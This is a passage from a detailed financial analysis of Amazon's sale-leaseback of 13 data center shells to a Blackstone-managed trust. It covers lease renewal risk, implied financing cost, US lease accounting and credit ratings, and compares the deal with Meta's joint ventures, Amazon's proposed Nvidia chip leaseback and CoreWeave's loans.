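The trust's main evidence that Amazon will stay is that hyperscale tenants have historically renewed more than 90% of their data center leases, according to its April filing, as CoStar News reported. The owners don't need a renewal rate that high. Even if the buildings would be worthless if Amazon left, a 60% chance of selling them for $6.9 billion would make the average sale price about $4.1 billion.

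But the figure comes from a company that was selling shares, and it reflects a much smaller market. Yearly data center leasing in the United States grew 37-fold between 2016 and 2025, according to Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, so most of today's large leases are too young to have come up for renewal. Tenants that did have to decide in recent years had few alternatives, because the data center vacancy rate fell from 10.2% in 2019 to 1.3% in 2025. Renewal rates also normally include tenants that stayed only because the landlord cut the rent.

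AWS probably expects to stay in a group of older data centers in northern Virginia beyond its current lease terms. COPT Defense Properties developed the buildings between 2013 and 2019 and kept a 10% stake, according to CommercialSearch's *Blackstone Lands $550M for Data Center Portfolio*. The leases had an average of 4.2 years left, or 21.5 with every extension, but AWS planned to invest nearly $12 billion in the buildings, including about $3.4 billion in permanent improvements. It would be unlikely to spend that much if it expected to leave in four years.

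The oldest of those buildings were about 12 years old at the time of the 2025 loan, and the trust's buildings will be about that age when their first leases end. So a shell of that age can still suit Amazon, at least in the country's largest data center market.

The same portfolio also had valuable land, which the trust lacks. CommercialSearch valued the portfolio at $1 billion and its land at nearly $879 million, far more than the $550 million loan. The New Carlisle campus, where the trust's nine Indiana buildings probably stand, was farmland until recently. At $15,000 an acre, a good price for Indiana farmland, all 1,200 acres would be worth $18 million. Land with a large power connection is worth much more, but the connection at New Carlisle may belong to Amazon.

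### Why Amazon might stay

Amazon's strongest reason to renew is the cost of installing new cooling and electrical equipment elsewhere. By year 12 it will have replaced the original servers, but much of the electrical equipment can last 20 years or more. Fitting out 647 megawatts elsewhere would cost about $4.7 billion at today's prices, based on the earlier estimate of roughly $7.3 million per megawatt for cooling and electrical equipment. That is nearly ten times the rent for year 13. Staying would save less than $4.7 billion, because some of the old equipment would need replacing anyway.

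Network links give Amazon another reason to stay in Indiana. A company that trains a large AI model across several buildings needs very fast connections between them, so the buildings work best as a group. If the trust's nine buildings are on the south campus at New Carlisle, giving them up would split a site that Amazon otherwise owns and could let a competitor move in next door.

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust puts most weight on scarcity. New applications for power take more than seven years in top markets, according to its August presentation, and some critical components take more than three years to arrive. On its August call, the trust put vacancy in its target markets at 0.4%. Amazon would find it hard to replace 647 megawatts under those conditions.

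That argument is good for 2026 but weaker for 2038, when the leases end. A company that applied for power today and waited seven years would have it in 2033. The trust's figures are also for established markets. Indiana and Mississippi attract data centers partly because power is easier to get there, so competitors can get it too.

Local opposition to new data centers may protect existing sites for longer. Brendan Lynch, a Barclays analyst, raised the issue on the August call, and the trust's managers agreed that opposition was growing and said developers would be building even more without it. If counties stop approving new sites, a finished building becomes harder to replace even where the utility has spare power.

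### Why Amazon might leave

New chips may need a different kind of building. An ordinary server rack, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe, uses roughly 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's NVL72 rack for AI uses about 120, and in 2025 the company announced a 600-kilowatt rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat from one cabinet, so these racks need liquid cooling. A 50-megawatt building could power 5,000 ordinary racks but only 83 of the largest, which would leave most of its floor empty.

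Amazon can replace the cooling in a powered shell without replacing the building, and in 2025 AWS introduced a liquid-cooling unit that it can install in existing data centers. The lasting limits are floors too weak for denser racks and ceilings too low for cooling pipes. A building with more space than its tenant needs is still useful if it has enough power, although the tenant has less reason to pay for the unused space.

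More efficient chips could raise or lower the rent. If computing per watt doubled every three years, the same 647 megawatts could power 16 times as much computing by 2038. The buildings would be worth more if demand for computing grew faster than that, but Amazon would need fewer of them if demand grew more slowly.

Demand for data centers could also be weak when the 12 years end. Leasing more than doubled in 2025, to 13 gigawatts, despite brief fears of a surplus that February, when analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts in the United States. The trust expected leasing to exceed 20 gigawatts in 2026. But 12 years is long enough for a surplus to appear, and vacancy was above 10% as recently as 2019.

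If Amazon has more data center capacity than it needs, it would probably give up rented buildings before closing its own, because leaving at the end of a lease saves the whole rent, while closing a building it owns saves only the running costs. Amazon is building 2.4 gigawatts of new capacity elsewhere in northern Indiana, so it could have newer space nearby.

Amazon is more likely to renew than to leave, especially at New Carlisle, but it is less certain to renew at the scheduled rent. It has alternatives, so it can credibly threaten to leave even if moving would be expensive. The rent cut the owners could absorb, about 40%, therefore matters as much to them as the renewal rate.

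### Who else could use the buildings

The possible tenants are other hyperscalers, AI developers and companies that rent out AI computing or equipped data center space. Several have already chosen the same states. In 2024, Microsoft and Google announced data centers in northern Indiana, at La Porte and Fort Wayne. In Mississippi, the developer Compass Datacenters chose Meridian, and the AI company xAI chose Southaven. The states are evidently acceptable to such companies, but the ones already there have their own sites to expand.

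The trust's managers said on the August call that they were "pretty agnostic" about what kind of AI work their tenants do. The kind of work matters little to a landlord while Amazon holds the lease. But a landlord looking for a new tenant in a remote place depends more on companies that train models, because they care less about being close to users.

A new tenant would have to fit out the shell unless Amazon left its equipment behind. At $7.3 million per megawatt, this would cost about $365 million for an average 50-megawatt building, excluding computers. Spread over 12 years at 7% interest, the fit-out would add about $0.92 million per megawatt a year to a rent of $0.54 million, for a total of $1.46 million. The equipped buildings in northern Virginia should rent for about $1.76 million per megawatt a year. The new tenant would save around 17% by choosing Indiana or Mississippi, which may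 not be enough to make up for the location and the work of fitting out an older shell.

The low price the trust paid helps here. Dina reported that Pell named the buildings' "basis", meaning what the owner pays for them, as one of their attractions. An owner with a low basis can offer a low rent and still make money. If the market rent fell by 20%, for example, the ventures could match it more easily than an owner that had paid twice as much for a similar shell.

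If the buildings sat empty, the ventures would lose rent and also have to pay the taxes, insurance and upkeep that Amazon now covers. Two years without rent would cost about $980 million. If a new tenant then paid 40% less than Amazon's scheduled rent, the residual value would be roughly $3.2 billion and the return before debt about 5.8% a year. That is slightly below the assumed 6% mortgage rate, so borrowing would have reduced the owners' return.

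### One tenant and two sites

On the August call, Pell said the trust's strategy had no power risk and offered "powerful downside protection", because every building would come with a lease to one of the world's most creditworthy tenants. Amazon's credit protects the rent for the first 12 years but not afterward, since a company rated AA can leave at the end of a lease as freely as a weak one. The claim about power is also too strong for these buildings. They have electricity today, but Global Data Center Hub reasonably says their later value depends on the power contracts.

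The trust had warned investors that it might depend on a few tenants, and at first it will have only one. This makes a high renewal rate less reassuring. A landlord with 100 unrelated leases and a 90% renewal rate can expect to lose about ten tenants and keep most of its income. The trust will depend on Amazon's decisions about two campuses, made at around the same time. If each campus had a 90% chance of renewal and the decisions were independent, there would be a 19% chance of losing at least one, but a change in Amazon's strategy could lead it to leave both.

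The Indiana campus has nine of the 13 buildings, or 69% of the total value if every building is worth the same. The table shows what would happen if Amazon renewed its leases on one of the two campuses at the scheduled rent and the other became worthless.

| Campus that Amazon renews | Sale price in year 12 | Yearly return before debt |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $6.9 billion | 9.75% |
| Indiana only | $4.8 billion | 7.7% |
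| Mississippi only | $2.1 billion | 4.3% |

The owners could lose the whole Mississippi campus and still earn more than 7%, but they would earn far less than that if they lost the Indiana buildings. Amazon's reasons to stay in Indiana therefore matter more to them than anything about the Mississippi site, and those reasons are the stronger ones if the Indiana buildings are at New Carlisle.

Location also affects how easily the owners could sell. The trust ranks markets by their maturity, the scale of demand and *liquidity*, which is how easily an owner can find a buyer at a fair price. Northern Virginia has many buyers and tenants, but in a smaller market the owners of an empty campus might have to accept the only offer they get.

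The trust has 12 years to reduce this risk by buying buildings with other tenants in other places. If it had $20 billion of property by 2038, losing one Amazon campus would hurt it far less. But it needs new money to grow, and its shares may stay cheap as long as investors worry about how much it depends on Amazon.

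## What the deal costs Amazon and how it is accounted for

When the deal closes, Amazon should receive about $4.4 billion before transaction costs. It could raise the same sum more cheaply by selling bonds, as it did several times in 2026, so it must want something from the sale besides cash.

### The proceeds beside Amazon's spending

In July, Amazon raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from about $200 billion to about $220 billion. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the company kept the higher figure in October and had spent $128 billion in 2025. The total includes robots, chips and satellites as well as data centers.

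Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and expects a significant increase in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call. The proceeds from the 13 data centers would cover a little over five days of spending at the third-quarter rate.

Amazon now spends more on property and equipment than its operations produce in cash. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported *free cash flow*, which is cash from operations minus that spending, of minus $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September. Operations produced $168.3 billion, so net spending on property and equipment was about $211 billion. The sale proceeds would cover about a tenth of the shortfall.

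Amazon had free cash flow of $11.2 billion in 2025, but in its second-quarter results Amazon (2026) reported minus $7.6 billion for the 12 months to June. The shortfall grew by about $35 billion in the next quarter. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the day of the October results, and D'Innocenzio listed the cash burn among investors' worries.

Amazon has covered the gap partly by borrowing:

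- In June it sold 14 billion Canadian dollars of notes, worth $10.04 billion, a record for Canada's corporate bond market according to Reuters' *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026).
- In July it began an eight-part sale of at least $25 billion, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, reported.
- In September it sold its first bonds in sterling, which raised £4.25 billion, or $5.76 billion, according to Sunil (2026), in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*.
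- On 1 December it priced $13 billion of convertible notes, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026).

These four bond sales raised about $54 billion in six months, 12 times what the data center deal should bring in. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors in October that Amazon could fund its plan, and the bond sales support that claim. Nothing suggests that Amazon had to sell buildings to keep operating.

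### The rent compared with a bond

The December notes are a rough guide to Amazon's borrowing costs. Their 0.75% interest rate understates those costs because buyers can also swap the notes for Amazon shares at $341.23 each, about 30% above the share price that day. Amazon is spending $1.385 billion of the proceeds on a *capped call*, a set of options that offsets the cost of such swaps up to a limit.

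After that expense and the banks' fees, Amazon has about $11.6 billion to use but must repay $13 billion in January 2030. Including interest, its borrowing cost is about 4.6% a year if the shares stay below $341.23. A 12-year bond would normally cost somewhat more than a three-year one, so the comparisons below assume 5%.

The sale of the buildings can be treated as a loan too. Amazon gets $5.0 billion of value at the start, counting the stake it keeps, and pays with rent and with whatever the buildings are worth when it leaves. Suppose it renews both times, the rent keeps rising 2.75% a year, and the buildings are worthless when it leaves after year 32. In millions of dollars:

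5,000 = sum of [350 × 1.0275^(t − 1) ÷ (1 + r)^t] for years 1 to 32

The rate r that solves this is about 8.5% a year. It changes with how long Amazon stays and what it gives up at the end.

| Amazon leaves after | Yearly cost if the buildings are then worthless | Yearly cost if they are still worth $5.0 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | −0.3% | 8.0% |
| 22 years | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 32 years | 8.5% | 9.1% |

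Only one of the six outcomes is cheaper than a 5% bond. More precisely, the sale is the cheaper choice after 12 years if the buildings are by then worth less than about $2.6 billion:

5,000 × 1.05^12 − sum of [rent in year t × 1.05^(12 − t)] = 8,979 − 6,394 = 2,585

If Amazon paid 6% on a bond, the threshold would be about $3.3 billion. Either way, the buildings would have to lose a third to a half of their value before the sale saved Amazon money.

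Amazon gets back about $50 million of the first year's rent through its stake, assuming the 6% mortgage rate used earlier. The remaining $300 million is 6.8% of the $4.4 billion in cash. Interest on a 5% bond for the same amount would cost $220 million a year.

The deal probably changes Amazon's taxes little at first. Rent, bond interest and depreciation are all deductible. If Amazon kept the buildings and borrowed $5.0 billion against them, it could deduct about $250 million of interest and roughly $115 million of depreciation in the first year, for a total of about $365 million. Under the deal, it will deduct about $350 million of rent. Amazon may also owe tax on any gain from the sale, but the gain depends on what it spent on the buildings, which is not public.

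### What the rent buys

The gap between 8.5% and 5% is partly a payment for risk. If the 13 buildings became useless, Amazon would still have to repay a bondholder in full, but the trust and its lenders would have to accept the loss.

If the buildings lost half their value by year 12 and the ventures still owed $2.5 billion, Amazon would lose its $0.6 billion stake, compared with a loss of $2.5 billion if it had kept the whole portfolio.

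The lease protects Amazon far better against the buildings being obsolete in 2038 than against a crash in AI demand in the next few years. If demand collapsed at the end of 2029, Amazon would still owe about $3.8 billion in rent for the remaining nine years.

Amazon's right to leave is also worth more if Amazon is unsure whether it will stay. If Amazon expects to stay for 32 years, it's paying a lot for a right it doesn't expect to use. At a 5% discount rate, 32 years of rent is worth about $7.8 billion today, $2.8 billion more than the buildings.

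金融界 argues instead that Amazon is giving up the assets that take longest to pay for themselves in order to buy processors and network equipment, which set it apart from competitors. AWS is profitable enough to make new equipment attractive. Its third-quarter operating income was $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, and Jassy expects sales to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But Amazon could buy the same processors with money from a 5% bond. The argument therefore explains why Amazon wants cash, but it doesn't explain the sale unless Amazon has some reason to limit its borrowing.

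Rojas writes that such deals shift the upfront construction cost to an outside investor. In this case, Amazon has already paid for construction and carried the risk of delays, and the trust is reimbursing it afterward. The eventual effect on Amazon's cash is similar.

Amazon may also want to establish another source of money before it needs one. An extra $100 million a year would be less than 0.1% of its operating income at the third-quarter rate, a small amount to spend to find out whether investors will buy its buildings. Amazon has also discussed a leaseback of Nvidia chips, according to Sean. The small size of the deal fits this explanation, but the explanation is a guess about Amazon's thinking.

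The only reason Amazon gives in Dina's report is much vaguer. Kalyanaraman said the partnership lets the company keep expanding responsibly. He did not mention the price, the risk of owning the buildings or Amazon's debt.

### When accounting rules recognize a sale

Amazon has not announced how it will account for the deal, so its likely treatment has to be inferred from the published terms. The Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the American rules, which cover leases in Topic 842 and revenue from customers in Topic 606. Under both, the main question in a sale-leaseback is whether the buyer has gained control of the property.

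Amazon is selling to ventures that it partly owns, so its accountants must decide who controls them. If Amazon controlled the ventures, it would have to include their buildings and mortgages in its own accounts as if nothing had been sold. The trust's 75.1% controlling interest makes Amazon's control unlikely. But accountants also consider who makes the most important decisions, and Amazon's veto rights are not public.

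The next step is to check whether the ventures have gained control of the buildings. Topic 606 lists five signs of control: the seller has a right to payment, and the buyer has legal title, has physical possession, has the main risks and rewards of ownership, and has accepted the property. In a leaseback the seller stays in the building, so physical possession is weak evidence of who controls it. Deloitte's *10.3 Determining Whether the Transfer of an Asset Is a Sale* therefore suggests giving extra weight to risks and rewards.

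A large residual value guarantee would count against accounting for the deal as a sale, because the seller would keep much of the risk that the data centers lose value. The trust has announced no such guarantee from Amazon, and the ventures should get both the title and most of the risk.

Accountants then classify the lease. An *operating lease* gives the tenant the use of a property for a limited time, while a *finance lease* gives the tenant so much of the property's value that the tenant has in effect bought it. If Amazon's lease were a finance lease, Amazon would in effect be buying the buildings back as it sold them, and it could not record a sale under the accounting rules. Bonadio's *How to Avoid a Failed Sale and Leaseback* calls this classification probably the most significant hurdle.

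A lease is a finance lease if it meets any of the five tests listed in *Accounting for sale and leaseback transactions* (Journal of Accountancy, 2020). The percentages in the table are the limits accountants commonly use.

| Test for a finance lease | Amazon's leases |
|---|---|
| The tenant becomes the owner at the end | The trust has announced no such term |
| The tenant has an option to buy that it is reasonably certain to use | The trust has announced no such option |
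| The lease covers a major part of the property's remaining life (75%) | 12 years is 30% of a 40-year life |
| The rent and any guaranteed residual value are worth substantially all of the property's value today (90%) | About 71% at a 5% discount rate |
| The property is so specialized that the landlord could not use it otherwise afterward | Unlikely, since another company could fit out the shells |

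An option to buy the buildings back would prevent Amazon from accounting for the deal as a sale, even if Amazon was unlikely to use it. The general rule allows such an option if the price is the market value when the option is used and nearly identical assets are readily available. Real estate cannot meet the second condition, because no two buildings stand on the same land.

Deloitte gives the example of a developer with four office buildings of the same design on one street. The developer sells one, rents it back for 15 years and keeps an option to repurchase it at market value. The deal counts as a loan, even though there are three similar buildings next door.

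A right of first offer or first refusal is less clear-cut. Deloitte advises companies to check whether the terms of such a right amount to an option to buy. If Amazon has a right to bid first when the trust sells, the wording of that right could affect Amazon's accounts.

### The present-value test

The fourth test in the table needs a calculation. A dollar of rent due in 12 years is worth less than a dollar today, so accountants discount each payment. If the tenant doesn't know the return built into the landlord's price, it uses the interest rate it would pay on a secured loan of similar length. At 5%, in millions of dollars:

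sum of [350 × 1.0275^(t − 1) ÷ 1.05^t] for years 1 to 12 = 3,561

3,561 ÷ 5,000 = 71%

This result depends little on the discount rate and far more on the length of the lease. The rate would have to be below about 1.3% for the present value of 12 years of rent to reach 90% of the buildings' value.

| Years counted | Share of a 40-year life | Value of the rent at 4% | At 5% | At 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
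| 12 | 30% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| 22 | 55% | 131% | 118% | 107% |
| 32 | 80% | 180% | 156% | 136% |

The 22-year and 32-year rows assume that the rent keeps rising on the same schedule. In both, the rent is worth more than the buildings, so including even one renewal would make the lease a finance lease. Accountants have to test each lease separately. At 5%, a lease would cross the 90% line at about 16 years, so a few leases could run longer than the 12-year average without becoming finance leases.

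Amazon must count a renewal period as part of the lease term if it is *reasonably certain* to renew, which is a high standard. Accountants look for strong economic reasons to stay, such as improvements that will still be valuable when the first term ends. According to Deloitte, an option to stay for most of a building's life does not by itself prevent the deal from being accounted for as a sale.

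Amazon and the trust have an interest in describing Amazon's possible lease renewal differently. The trust reassures shareholders by citing the high rate at which hyperscalers renew. To report a sale, Amazon must conclude that its renewal is not reasonably certain, despite the billions of dollars of equipment it may install. These positions are compatible because hyperscalers' past renewal rate doesn't determine what Amazon will do in 2038. Deloitte also notes that a buyer and a seller may reasonably reach different conclusions about whether a sale took place. Still, Amazon's judgment becomes harder to defend if the trust makes a more convincing case that Amazon will renew.

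Amazon and the trust could not get around these rules by agreeing on an inflated price and adding the difference to the rent, because the seller has to treat any part of the price above market value as a loan.

### What stays on the balance sheet

The data centers will probably leave Amazon's balance sheet, the list of what it owns and owes, as the Chinese headline on 金融界's article says. Amazon's obligation to pay rent will stay on it, because Topic 842 requires companies to report nearly all leases longer than a year as liabilities.

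Journal of Accountancy works through a smaller case. A company has a building on its books at $18 million, sells it for $20 million, and rents it back for ten years. It removes the building from its books and records a $2 million gain. It also records a lease liability of about $12.3 million, the present value of the rent, and an asset of the same size for its right to use the building.

If the company also has an option to buy the building back for $12 million after five years, the transaction is a failed sale for accounting purposes. The company keeps the building on its books, continues to depreciate it, and records the $20 million as a debt. Crowe's *Accounting treatment for sale and leaseback transactions* describes the same treatment for any failed sale.

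For Amazon, the two treatments differ less than the phrase "off the balance sheet" suggests. The next table assumes that Amazon values the buildings at $5.0 billion in its accounts, so there is no gain, and ignores transaction costs.

| $ billion | Before the deal | Successful sale | Failed sale, or a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Cash from the deal | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Stake in the ventures | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
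| Right to use the buildings | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Lease liability | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Debt | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |

A successful sale adds $3.6 billion to Amazon's reported liabilities, only about $0.8 billion less than the $4.4 billion that borrowing the same cash would add.

The lease liability shrinks as Amazon pays rent and reaches zero at the end of year 12. If Amazon renewed for ten years at the scheduled rent, it would report a new liability of about $4.2 billion, which is larger than the original because the rent would be higher. Amazon would have to report the new liability as soon as renewal became reasonably certain, possibly years before the first term ended.

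Amazon will probably report its 24.9% stake under the *equity method*, which investors use when they have significant influence over a company but not control. The stake would appear as a single asset of about $0.6 billion. It would grow with Amazon's share of the ventures' profits and shrink with each payment Amazon received from them. The ventures' $2.5 billion of mortgages would not appear in Amazon's accounts, even though Amazon's rent pays the interest.

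Accounting for the deal as a sale would slightly lower Amazon's operating income. Under an operating lease, Amazon would record the average rent, about $408 million, as an expense each year from the start. If it still owned the data centers, it would record about $110 million a year in depreciation. The difference of roughly $300 million is about 0.3% of Amazon's annualized third-quarter operating income. Any interest Amazon saves by not borrowing would not change operating income, which is calculated before interest.

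The deal could initially improve Amazon's free cash flow by up to $4.4 billion if it qualifies as a sale under accounting rules, because Amazon subtracts the proceeds of property sales from its spending on property and equipment. If the deal closes in December, the improvement should appear in the fourth-quarter results. If it doesn't qualify as a sale, the cash would count as borrowing and leave free cash flow unchanged. Amazon has some reason to prefer sale treatment because investors are worried about cash burn. In later years, the rent would reduce Amazon's operating cash flow, and so its free cash flow, by $350 million or more.

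### How rating agencies count the lease

Credit rating agencies treat leases differently when they measure a company's debt. S&P and Moody's generally include lease liabilities, even those from operating leases. Fitch usually treats rent as a running cost and leaves the liability out, except in industries that rely heavily on leasing. An agency can also count more than the reported liability if it expects the tenant to stay much longer than the lease term used in the tenant's accounts.

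The sale adds about $3.6 billion to Amazon's debt under the first method, while a bond would add $4.4 billion, so the sale leaves Amazon room to borrow about $0.8 billion more. The sale leaves room for the full $4.4 billion under Fitch's usual method, but even that is less than a tenth of what Amazon borrowed in its four bond sales since June. If Amazon renewed at the scheduled rent, S&P and Moody's would also add the new $4.2 billion liability to its debt.

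## Other ways technology companies finance data centers and chips

Hyperscalers still borrow mainly by selling bonds, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Hyperscalers also raise money through separate companies that own the buildings or chips and rent them back. These deals differ in what the separate company owns, who owns that company, how long the tenant must pay, who loses if the property falls in value, and how much of the money is debt.

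### Ordinary bonds

A company that sells bonds owns whatever it buys with the money, so it bears the whole loss if its buildings or chips lose value. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $58.75 billion of bonds outstanding, with a market value of $55.94 billion (Meta, 2026). Bondholders had a paper loss of nearly 5%, but Meta still owed the full amount.

Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with terms over five years. The cost of insuring their debt against default rose, especially for companies with lower credit ratings. The BIS attributes the increase to the amount of new debt and doubts about whether the projects will pay off. Technology companies' share of all bonds sold by non-financial companies rose from 11.6% in 2024 to 16.7% in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook*. A company that expects to borrow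 for years therefore has a reason to find other investors before bond buyers ask for much higher rates.

### Meta's Louisiana campus

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build and own a data center campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture.

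The venture expects to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment. The property news site Bisnow puts the campus's initial capacity at 2 gigawatts, so the cost is about $13.5 million per megawatt. BXDC is paying $7.7 million per megawatt for shells that probably come without most of that equipment.

Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by invest24, a page of investor's notes. Debt is therefore about 92% of the total, compared with half in the Amazon deal. According to the notes, the debt is rated A+, one step below Meta's own rating, and its interest rate is 2.25 percentage points above that of US government bonds.

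Meta's leases begin in 2029 and last four years, though Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years. Hyperscale leases typically run for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Meta has promised $12.31 billion in rent, or 46% of the campus's cost. Amazon's rent over 12 years should total about 98% of the value of its buildings.

Meta's residual value guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. It applies if Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it and certain other conditions are met. For example, if a building's guaranteed value is $3.0 billion and the building is then worth $1.8 billion, Meta pays the $1.2 billion difference. If the building is worth $3.5 billion, Meta pays nothing.

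The thresholds for the whole campus total about $28 billion, slightly more than the campus costs to build, and they fall over time. Meta owns a fifth of the campus but could therefore bear most of a fall in its value. Meta considers a payment unlikely and has recorded no liability.

In its March accounts, Meta put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion:

- about $28 billion under the guarantee
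- $12.31 billion in rent
- $2.37 billion for the stake it already holds
- about $3.3 billion, by subtraction, that it still has to put in

That is 1.7 times the cost of the campus. The comparable total for Amazon, 12 years of rent plus its $0.6 billion stake, is about $5.5 billion, or 1.1 times the value of the buildings.

### Meta's El Paso campus

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a very similar venture with the investment manager BlackRock for a 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The campus should cost about $14 billion and start operating in 2028. Meta again has a four-year lease that it can extend to 20 years, and its guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion.

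The debt is $12.5 billion, or $12.6 billion according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the banks. In both of Meta's ventures, the debt is larger than the outside investors' 80% share of the building costs. The extra money probably covers interest during construction, when the ventures receive no rent.

By the end of September 2026, Meta's maximum exposure to the two ventures had reached $68.4 billion, according to Sean. Most of that exposure comes from the guarantees.

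### Amazon's plan for its Nvidia chips

Amazon wants to move about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) and lease them back. An SPV is a company that exists only to own particular assets and borrow against them. The Financial Times reported the plan in October 2026, according to KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*. Amazon had spent several weeks asking investors whether they were interested. ServerNews later wrote that AWS had decided to make the transfer, but in mid-November Sean still said only that Amazon had discussed it.

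The chips are Grace Blackwells, which combine two AI processors with one general-purpose processor. According to Deutscher's *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* (2026), a unit costs an estimated $60,000 to $70,000, so $8 billion would cover 114,000 to 133,000 units. Deutscher places them in five data centers, but KSL and IT之家's *消息称亚马逊考虑剥离并回租80亿美元英伟达Grace Blackwell AI芯片* (2026) both describe more than ten data centers in five states, so Deutscher probably mistook the number of states for the number of data centers.

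Reports also differ about who would own the SPV. KSL reports that Amazon plans to offer investors an equity stake of up to 10%, which could mean Amazon keeps the other 90%. According to RYT9's *Amazon เล็งขายชิป Nvidia* (2026), the SPV would raise at most 10% of its money from equity, all of it owned by outsiders, and the rest from debt. RYT9's version is more plausible because Amazon wants the chips off its balance sheet. If Amazon owned 90% of the SPV, it would normally have to count the chips and the debt as its own.

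If RYT9's account is right, the SPV would have at least $7.2 billion of debt and at most $800 million of equity. The length of the lease and any guarantee from Amazon are not public.

### Why chips are riskier than buildings

AI hardware lasts about four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), while a building can last 40. A chip can also lose most of its value while it still works. Nvidia's newest processor, Rubin, is several times faster than the ones Amazon wants to transfer, according to Deutscher. If a new chip costs the same as an old one did and does three times the work, the old one is worth at most a third of its original price to a buyer who can get either. It may be worth even less in a data center with limited power, because it uses electricity that could run a better chip.

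The owner of a chip therefore has to recover almost all its money from rent, and quickly. Suppose investors pay $8 billion, want 6% a year and expect the chips to be worthless after five years. In billions of dollars:

yearly rent = 8 × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06^−5) = 1.9

That is 24% of the price a year. The rent on BXDC's buildings starts at 7% because the owners expect to have valuable buildings to sell or rent out after year 12.

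If Amazon could return the chips after two years at that rent, investors would still need to recover $5.1 billion, or 63% of what they paid. A longer lease would protect them but make it harder for Amazon to remove the chips from its books. Under the usual limits for a sale-leaseback, the lease has to cover less than 75% of the chips' remaining life, or three years and nine months of a five-year life. The promised rent also has to be worth less than about 90% of the chips' price. Investors would have to recover the other 10%, about $800 million, from a renewal or from selling used chips. The SPV reportedly has at most that much equity, so its equity investors may bear the risk that the chips lose value faster than expected.

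Chips have some advantages over shells. An owner can ship chips to a customer anywhere but can lease a shell in Mississippi only to tenants willing to use it there. Old chips also hold their value better when new ones are hard to get, and the law firm Pinsent Masons lists queues for chips among buyers' current problems.

### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave buys AI chips and rents out computing to companies such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It pays for many of the chips with loans secured on particular customers' contracts. According to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company signed an $8.5 billion loan of this kind in March 2026, reportedly secured on contracts with Meta. CoreWeave expects its next loan to cover more than 90% of the related spending at a cost of 7% to 7.5% a year. Bloomberg reported that this loan would be about $4.5 billion and also backed by a Meta contract.

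Lenders are relying on Meta's credit, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing. If CoreWeave installs the chips late, Meta may be able to cancel. BXDC has less of this risk because Amazon owes rent even if its chips arrive late.

### The financings compared

| Financing | Property | Owner | How long the tenant is bound | Who bears a fall in value | Debt |
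|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and BXDC | 13 finished shells | BXDC 75.1%, Amazon 24.9% | 12 years on average | The owners, then the lenders | 50% |
| Meta, Louisiana | Buildings, power and cooling | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | 4 years from 2029 | Mostly Meta, for 16 years | About 92% |
| Meta, El Paso | Buildings, power and cooling | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% | 4 years, starting in 2028 | Mostly Meta, for 16 years | About 90% of cost |
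| Amazon chips (proposed) | $8 billion of Nvidia chips | Probably outside investors | Not public | Depends on the lease and any guarantee | At least 90% |
| CoreWeave's next loan | AI chips | CoreWeave | Depends on the contract and on delivery | CoreWeave, then the lenders | Over 90% of spending |
| Ordinary bonds | Whatever the company buys | The company | No lease | The company | 100% |

### Warnings about debt off the balance sheet

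Amazon, Google and seven other technology companies together have $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Deutscher cites. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the off-balance-sheet commitments of five large technology companies equaled 113% of their adjusted debt, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Counting those commitments as debt would more than double their adjusted debt.

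Large totals like these can combine very different commitments. At the end of March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not started and another $237.67 billion of contracts it could not cancel, mostly for cloud computing, servers and data centers. A lease for a building that investors paid for with borrowed money is a lot like a loan, while an order for servers is less like one because Meta gets the servers when it pays.

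Either way, the commitments limit what Meta can do with its future cash. Meta had $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments at the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). If that figure covers the same kinds of contracts as the earlier $237.67 billion, the total nearly doubled in six months.

The BIS article calls deals like Meta's "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but stay mostly off the company's balance sheet. A joint venture or SPV borrows the money, often from *private credit* funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies), and repays it with the rent the technology company pays. Bankers say this is becoming the usual way to finance AI data centers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

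The article describes three ways that trouble could spread:

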